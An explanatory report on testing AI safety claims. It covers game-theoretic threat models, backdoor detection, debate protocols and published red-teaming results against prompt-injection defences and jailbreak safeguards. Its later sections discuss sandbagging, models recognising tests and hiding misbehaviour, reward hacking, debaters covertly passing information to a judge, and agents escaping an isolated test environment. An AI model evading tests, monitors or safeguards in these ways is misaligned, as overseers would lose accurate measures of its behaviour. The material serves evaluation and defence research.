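Partial specifications are useful because some of these parts are computable. A program can check that the sums in a reply are correct, that every quotation appears word for word in its source, and that the reply contains no address from a private list. A reply that fails any of these checks fails φ, so the software can reject it, and an engineer may be able to prove that the software always rejects such replies. But passing every check doesn't establish φ, because a reply can quote its sources accurately and still mislead the reader by leaving something out.

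Sometimes a developer can replace a claim about outputs with one that is easier to check. Villa and colleagues argue that a model can't hide its training data from users without becoming less useful. They recommend removing private data before training, or letting only authorised users see the outputs of a model trained on it. A program can check whether a dataset contains a particular record much more easily than it can check whether a model will ever reveal that record.

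This obstacle can shrink, because no theorem establishes it for all possible specifications. If people agree on a narrower definition of manipulation or compile better records of facts, programs will be able to check more of φ. Until then, the rest needs human judgement or a fallible judge model.

### Weights that other people can retrain

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain them. A claim that no version of the model will give dangerous instructions therefore covers every possible setting of the weights, and no check on the original weights can establish it. Filters and monitors don't help, because someone who runs their own copy can leave them out.

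A more realistic claim is that an attacker with a stated amount of data, computing power and skill can't remove the safeguards. A proof would have to cover every training run within those limits, but the network verifiers described earlier work only on fixed weights. The evidence therefore has to come from people who try to remove the safeguards.

The evidence gives little reason to rely on safeguards that developers add by ordinary training. Ball and colleagues experimented with fine-tuned versions of three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. All three answer harmful questions unless a filter stops them, so any safeguards in the original weights did not prevent this.

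Research from 2024 that Ball and colleagues cite suggests why such safeguards are fragile. Lee and colleagues found that a common training method taught a model to avoid toxic output without removing what the model had learned about producing such output. Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If the knowledge is still in the weights, further training probably only has to make the model use it again. These findings don't show how much further training is needed, or how long a safeguard designed to resist retraining would last.

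Goldwasser and colleagues use signature backdoors to show that a planted behaviour can survive some further training. But in their example, a bank doesn't know what behaviour it is trying to remove, whereas someone who wants to remove a safeguard can see whether the model still refuses.

Differential privacy is an exception, because its guarantee also covers retraining. Further training can't make VaultGemma reveal more about a protected sequence than its ε and δ allow, unless the new training data contains information about that sequence.

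## Describing the adversary as a game

Any claim about an adaptive adversary has to state what the adversary can do, whether that means retraining a published model or planting text on a web page. Game theory offers a standard way to write this down and work out what follows. Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads web pages, and an attacker wants to make it leak private data. The threat model becomes a game once it specifies six things:

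| Part of the game | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who makes choices | The company and one attacker |
| Moves | What each player can do | The company installs one of two defences, and the attacker plants one of two texts |
| Knowledge | What each player knows when choosing | The attacker knows how both defences work |
| Order | Who commits first | The company installs its defence before the attacker plants a text |
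| Budget | How much each player can spend | The attacker gets one attempt |
| Payoffs | What each player wants | The attacker wants a high attack success rate, and the company wants a low one |

This game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss.

### Why order and secrecy matter

Suppose the success rates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Attack A | Attack B |
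|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Defence 2 | 80% | 10% |

A company that tests defence 1 only against attack A will report an attack success rate of 5%. The figure is correct for attack A, but an attacker who knows the company uses defence 1 will choose attack B and succeed 90% of the time. Against defence 2, the same attacker will choose attack A and succeed 80% of the time.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) sees it before responding. As the leader, the company should install defence 2, which limits the attacker to 80% rather than 90%. If the company could see the attack before choosing a defence, it would answer A with defence 1 and B with defence 2, limiting the attacker to 10%. The result therefore depends on who commits first, even when the attacks and defences are the same.

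The company can also choose at random and keep the choice secret. If it picks defence 1 with probability p, the success rates in percent are

attack A: 5p + 80(1 − p)

attack B: 90p + 10(1 − p)

The two are equal when p = 70/155, or about 45%, and both attacks then succeed about 46% of the time. Any other p makes one of the attacks more successful. This 46% is the game's minimax value, the lowest success rate the company can guarantee against an attacker who responds as well as possible. In general, if p(d) is the probability of defence d and s(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against it, the value is

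v = min over p of max over a of Σ p(d)·s(d, a), summed over all defences d.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the other side can guarantee the same value by randomising too. Here the attacker does this by using attack A about 52% of the time. The company can therefore publish the 45% without losing anything, as long as it hides which defence it has drawn. If the attacker can find that out, for instance by planting a harmless text and watching how the assistant reacts, the success rate rises to about 85%.

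The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as secrecy. If the company draws a new defence for every attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company draws once and keeps that defence, an attacker who tries A and then B succeeds about 86% of the time. Randomising is most useful when a failed attempt exposes the attacker.

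With language models, who moves first depends on which decision the game describes. A developer sets the weights before anyone writes a prompt, but the model writes its reply after seeing the prompt. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender responds to it. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats the defender as moving first in each round, because the attacker reads every reply before writing the next prompt. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender decides how much to spend on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for one. In the paper's simulations, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely.

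### Catching a backdoor when someone uses it

The order of moves also affects whether a defender can catch a backdoor. Someone who inspects a model before deployment doesn't know the trigger, and some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient inspector. A monitor that checks inputs at run time has an advantage, because an attacker must send the trigger through it to use the backdoor.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this situation as a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

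1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with x\*. The defender has to tell which it is.

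The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D. The game assumes that the attacker cannot choose the trigger. Otherwise defence would be impossible, because f\* could look as much like an honest function as f does. This assumption favours the defender, since many real attackers can choose the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. To win, the defender runs the function on random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and uses it to predict the suspicious input's label. The defender repeats this several times and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the label the function itself gives. Random inputs rarely include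 the few whose labels the attacker changed, so the new functions usually predict the label the suspicious input had before the attack. In a very flexible class, though, the labels of other inputs reveal too little to predict the suspicious input's label.

Some classes allow a much faster method. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about single bits of the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,024 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor changes at most one input in 2^40. The probability that a random input reaches a given leaf k questions deep is 2^−k, so the chance that a random input needs 20 or more questions is at most 1,024 × 2^−20, or about 0.1%.

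Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after j questions in the honest tree and k in the backdoored one. Every input with the same answers to all these questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total, so j + k must be at least 40. The trigger is random, so j is almost certainly below 20, and k is then above 20. The defender can therefore catch the trigger by counting the questions and raising the alarm at 20.

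Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially everything a computer can calculate in a reasonable time. The attacker scrambles both functions so thoroughly that no efficient program can tell the two cases apart, even when given the trigger. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but trained networks can also be hard to read for more mundane reasons. Judging inputs at run time therefore gives the defender an advantage but doesn't guarantee success.

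### Debate as a game that rewards honesty

A developer can also design a game so that an AI system's best strategy is to be honest. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The idea is that a false answer must depend on a mistake, and the opponent can lead the judge to it. For example, debaters arguing about a large program might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the program.

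If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of steps the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit with an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers. A debater claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that the argument contains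 a mistake. But neither can say which range is wrong, because that would require finding a factor, which is infeasible.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If she can't tell where her own argument fails, she can't exploit Bob's estimates. The researchers prove that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, using not much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. The guarantee is for a Stackelberg game with Alice as the leader, because Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

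*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result with a simpler protocol. After Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, Bob either picks one to debate next or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a more than one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support her claim, a single mistake could overturn the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

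The general theorem replaces the four with a number ρ that measures sensitivity. Over d rounds, Bob follows a false claim all the way to the judge with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so 293 repetitions catch a dishonest Alice with 99% probability. Checking every subclaim would mean looking at 99^3, or about 970,000. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. This holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

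These theorems assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly and that an honest debater can find a stable argument. They also assume that training leads the debaters to good strategies and that the verdict is all that matters.

### Debate with real judges

Experiments show that debate can help human judges, but the judges are still often wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies. About half of the participants started with a false belief. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that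 increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller gain of 6.9% on claims about COVID-19. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who relied on concrete evidence were more accurate, but no way of reasoning protected judges from the biases studied.

Debate has had mixed results when a weaker AI model is the judge. In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation based on code and logic tasks. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. A single critique gave most of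 the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the step-by-step narrowing in the theorems contributed little on these tasks.

There is some evidence that honesty gives debaters an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training models by debate makes them less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. But they also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

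Even with a perfect judge, a debater can choose among winning arguments for reasons of its own, because its payoff depends only on the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study an earlier protocol in which a debater estimates a probability at each step and loses a challenge only if the estimate is too far off. By making its estimates slightly too high or too low, a debater can pass the judge information about an unrelated question and still win with a correct answer. Each estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors that persist over several rounds limits this but gives the judge more work.

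### Strong players that still lose

Developers also use games to train models to resist attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which an attacker writes prompts and a defender answers them. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. Suppose the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender's reward would always be −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender therefore answers every prompt safely, at least according to the scoring model. The argument is valid, but it doesn't prove that training reaches an equilibrium.

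The board game Go is a good test of this, because its rules define every possible move and the best programs learn by playing against themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of games against one version, even though amateurs can easily beat it. It won by making KataGo misjudge a group of stones that forms a ring. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

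Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training. The original adversary then never won, but further training against the new version brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games with a different trick.
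- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final version beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. When KataGo searched eight times as much per move, this adversary won only 4%, but another still won 42% even with far more search.
- They also built a Go program on a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to see whether the network's design was to blame. An adversary using a variant of the ring attack won 78% of games.

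Testing the first two defences on a fixed set of the old adversaries would have given excellent results, just as testing defence 1 with attack A gives 5%. The defences made attacks harder, but the programs were not close to the minimax strategy, even though they played at a superhuman level.

Majumdar and Chavan give conditions under which repeated attack and repair does succeed. Suppose there are N possible attacks, testers have at least a chance ε of finding each unrepaired one in every round, every repair works, and no update undoes an earlier repair. Then

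Pr[some attack still works after t rounds] ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

With a million attacks and ε = 1%, about 1,700 rounds are enough for 95% confidence. But this value of ε means that testers find about 10,000 attacks in the first round if all of them still work. If they find one per round and each repair blocks only that attack, they need a million rounds. Blocking whole families of attacks needs fewer rounds, but in Go even variants of the same trick got past the defence. Finding new attacks there also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because a model accepts longer conversations, developers may eventually block each attack and still always have one that works.

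### Moves that the game leaves out

Outside board games, the list of moves may also be incomplete. Suppose the company hasn't thought of attack C, which succeeds 70% of the time against either defence. The company will still calculate a value of 46%, but an attacker who uses C will succeed 70% of the time. Adding an attack to the game can raise the attacker's success rate but never lower it, so for a given set of defences, a value calculated from known attacks is a lower bound on the risk.

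For the same reason, a game based on the testers' description of OpenAI's isolated test environment would have left out the agents' escape through the package registry in July 2026.

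## Running an adversarial evaluation and reading its result

A game built from known attacks leaves out the ones nobody has thought of, so someone has to look for them. An adversarial evaluation is a search for attacks on a particular system, under rules the testers set in advance.

### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that reads web pages and can open its user's private files. It first writes down the threat model. For example, the attacker controls one web page, can try 1,000 versions of it, and wins if the assistant sends any part of a private file to an outside address. The threat model should also list the protections in force. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production, so they measure only one layer of protection.

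The company then tells the attackers how the defence works, since real attackers may learn this from a published paper, a former employee or their own experiments. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this information helps attackers against MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. On Meta's Llama 3.3 model, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% when the researchers gave it full details of the design.

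The test should use both automated search and skilled people. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 scenarios. A search program broke 69% of them, while participants in their online competition together broke all 29. The difference is partly because the program had only one run at each scenario, while many people could try. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Skilled testers also use programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when a system refused to give dangerous instructions, Xander Davies's red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered.

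The company should fix a budget and a stopping rule before the test, such as 400 hours of expert work and 10,000 automated attempts. Otherwise it could stop after a week without a successful attack and report that nobody had found anything. If engineers repair a flaw partway through, the count has to start again, because the earlier attempts were on a different system. The budget should also cover a control test, in which the same attackers try the assistant without the defence. If they fail at that too, their failure against the defended version is no evidence that the defence works.

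Someone then has to check each success by hand, because automated scores can be wrong. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacking model earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the scores did not measure how well the defence worked. A real jailbreak can also produce a poor answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two jailbreak techniques to difficult science questions. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 32% with one technique and to 49% with the other. Testers should therefore record how useful each answer would be to an attacker.

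The final report should give the number of attempts, hours and successes, the attackers' skill and access, the version of the system and the date. A count of successes means little without the number of attempts. For example, the AI Security Institute reports that a red-teaming exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but that figure alone doesn't show how often an attack works.

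The report should also cover how much the defenses hinder honest users, because a system that refuses everything would pass any test of this kind. Two of the filters that Nasr and colleagues studied lowered the completion rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Researchers first learned from image classifiers how misleading a weak evaluation can be. They published many defences against small harmful changes to pictures, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes one way a test can miss an attack. Attack programs such as projected gradient descent follow the gradient, which shows how each small change in the input affects the output. Some defences make the gradient useless without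 removing the harmful inputs, so the attack program fails until someone adapts it to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed that defences could fail even when their designers had tested them with adaptive attacks, because those attacks were too weak.

Nasr and colleagues think that evaluations of language model defences are now worse than evaluations of image classifiers were a decade ago. Many researchers reuse a fixed set of attacks, and others run general-purpose attack programs without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

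All their attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some candidates, score the results, keep the best and revise them. They fall into four families, which need different levels of access:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to work out which changes in wording bring it closer to the forbidden output. They are unreliable, because text can't change by tiny amounts as a picture can. Nasr and colleagues used this method against only one defence.
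- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks. For each case, this model had 32 sessions of five attempts, and the scores that guided its training relied partly on the target's word probabilities.
- Search asks a language model to improve on promising earlier attempts, using the target's replies and another model's rating from 1 to 10. Each case had a limit of 800 queries.
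- Human red teaming took place in a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers didn't tell them which model or defence they faced.

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the automated method they thought most likely to work. Where they tested several models, the prompt-injection results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

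| Type of defence | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate filter model | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON 89%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

These figures aren't a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each one using the method in its original paper. They checked all the attacks by hand. In the competition, people found successful attacks for every scenario.

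Two of the prompting defences show how different the results of the two kinds of test can be. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On the fixed attack set that comes with AgentDojo, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues put the success rate of their search attack above 95% for both defences. The results for each underlying model are more varied. In each cell, the success rate of the fixed attack set comes first and that of the search attack second:

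| Underlying model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attacks succeeded only 5% of the time on that model, so Spotlighting contributed little to the low rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted all the fixed attacks without any defence, so those attacks couldn't have shown whether a defence helped that model.

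GPT-5 Mini is also an exception to the 95% figure. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate on it from 75% to 47%, which is a real improvement if it holds up in repeated runs. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would produce a high success rate on this model too, but they didn't test that. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defences barely slowed the attack. The median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and 14 with either one.

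Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because an injection against them is bound to fail in most of the scenarios the study selected. The results therefore apply to defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, and don't weaken a proof about the software around the model.

### Tests of deployed safeguards

AI companies now protect some of their models with several layers of safeguards, and breaking them takes more work than it used to. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. This took them 10 minutes on the older system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the newer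 one, where they had to invent a new attack. Once jailbroken, the older system complied with 98% of the requests and the newer one with 89%.

By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely even for a single model. One took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. A model with public weights took 20 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) attributes the gains in robustness to investment in engineering.

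The institute also tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had specified took six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, so the six-hour result applies only to the earlier one. It also doesn't show that progress has stopped since the seven-hour result, because that test was about biology. The institute suggests that safeguards may be easier to build for subjects with few harmless uses, but much ordinary security work looks like hacking.

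Anthropic's results come from programmes that pay people to break its safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had to find a single method that made the protected model answer eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

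| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Participants reported that the four universal attacks on the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the only high-risk attack on it took 30 hours to find.

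Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust of the four, but one successful attack is too few to establish that. If it were as easy to break as the two-stage version and attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the previous generation, that chance would still be about 12%. The four versions also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments along the way.

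OpenAI relies heavily on automated attacks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

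This comparison may overstate the improvement because OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier models, so those models are likely to do worse on them. To check whether Astra's robustness extends to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that could change their approach over several turns.

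### What happens over many attempts

An attacker with a very low success rate per attempt may still be likely to succeed eventually. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2% and n = 1,000, that chance is about 86%.

Rates this low occur in practice. In one challenge in Nasr and colleagues' competition, participants broke GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching even though only 0.2% of submissions succeeded. OpenAI reports that robustness to prompt injections in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query with Astra. If queries were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success, up from 18. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can easily send 330 emails with a program.

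Attempts are rarely independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that attacks succeed once in 500 attempts on every task, or that they always succeed on one task in 500 and never on the others. In the second case, someone who makes 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only a 0.2% chance of success, but someone who can search for the weak task will succeed every time after finding it.

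When each attempt builds on earlier ones, later attempts may also add little. Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied a lot between runs. Restarting it several times would probably have found more than a single longer run would.

However, an attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attack scored poorly at first. Midway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack, so its early success rate no longer predicted how often it would succeed.

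People also learn which attacks work. The competition offered a prize for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so participants kept submitting shorter versions of attacks that had already worked. The share of successful submissions is therefore a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, that share was 9% without PromptGuard and 24% with it.

Measuring success at several budgets is therefore better than calculating it from a single rate. OpenAI does this in its tests with adaptive attackers, where the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. A developer can limit n by blocking accounts that keep triggering the safeguards, although an attacker may be able to open new ones.

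### What a null result supports

When attackers find nothing, the result is evidence only about that amount of effort, by those attackers, at that date. Participants in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak for the production classifiers in 1,736 hours. A calculation like the earlier binomial bounds would put the discovery rate below about one per 580 hours, with 95% confidence, but only for similar work by similar people with similar tools.

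The result for the two-stage version depended heavily on who attacked it. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The participants' null result therefore did not show that no universal jailbreak existed.

The null result is still some evidence, because the same kind of programme had turned up four universal jailbreaks for the previous generation. This shows that attackers in such a programme can break a weaker system. A null result from attackers who have never broken anything comparable would be much weaker evidence.

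Null results also go out of date. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test run without such a tool is weak evidence of safety against attackers who now have one. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on its new models, which is a sensible way to check that earlier repairs still work, but a fixed set of attacks can't replace a new search. A null result is also informative about real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

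### Unlimited attackers and the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with more computing power than most real attackers have, but their attacks needed few resources. The search attack never used more than 800 queries per case, and against most combinations of model and defence its median successful run took fewer than 100. Many ordinary attackers could run that many queries. The argument that a defence can be worth having even if a very well-funded attacker could break it is therefore a weak objection to these results.

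The objection is stronger against treating every successful attack as equally bad. The AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, so a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" wouldn't distinguish the system that took 10 minutes to break from the one that took seven hours. The institute also expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. The effort needed to break a system is the more useful measure when most attackers are unskilled, when the harm requires many separate successes, or when the developer can notice attacks and repair the weakness. Delay can also be valuable because it gives governments and other defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

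But an attack only has to be found once. The 10-minute jailbreak was quick because someone had already published the weakness. If an attack can spread faster than the developer can repair the system, the relevant measure is the effort needed to copy it, which may be close to zero. Developers can't repair copies of a model whose weights are public. When a single successful attack would disprove a safety claim and have severe consequences, as with a claim about help with biological weapons, testers should therefore assume very capable attackers and still report how much effort each success took.

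For lesser harms, a developer can compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would gain. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work at 200 euros an hour, or 1,400 euros. If the assistant's software provably never pays out more than 100 euros per user, attacking one user loses money. An attacker who can reuse the jailbreak on 15 or more users could still make a profit, so the developer also has to consider how quickly it would notice the first few thefts.

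## When the model under test may be the adversary

A developer may want to claim that a model has no hidden aim, or that it didn't deliberately underperform on a test (sandbagging). These claims differ from claims about human attackers because the model may respond to the test itself. For this reason, Seth and Sankarapu don't think behavioural tests can rule out a hidden aim.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share w of tests. Testers will then observe

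observed rate = (1 − w) · r.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low. When testers observe misbehaviour in 0.2% of runs, the real rate is 0.4% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 20% if it recognises 99% of them. A proof about the software around the model avoids this problem because it holds for any output the model could produce, but it doesn't show what the model is trying to do.

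### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

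Some of this may come from recognizing writing style. In one experiment, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores. Also, a model that answers correctly when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

The opposite can happen too, when a model's internal state reflects the difference but its text never mentions it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. They built a linear probe for each model from the average difference between its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on prompts that mentioned a real user and on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. The probe measured how far other prompts lay along that direction. At the best layer, it separated ordinary chat from benchmark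 questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness.

The probe may partly be detecting differences in wording between benchmark questions and chat. It also worked, though less well, on two of the models before they were trained as assistants, so its success isn't evidence of a plan to deceive testers.

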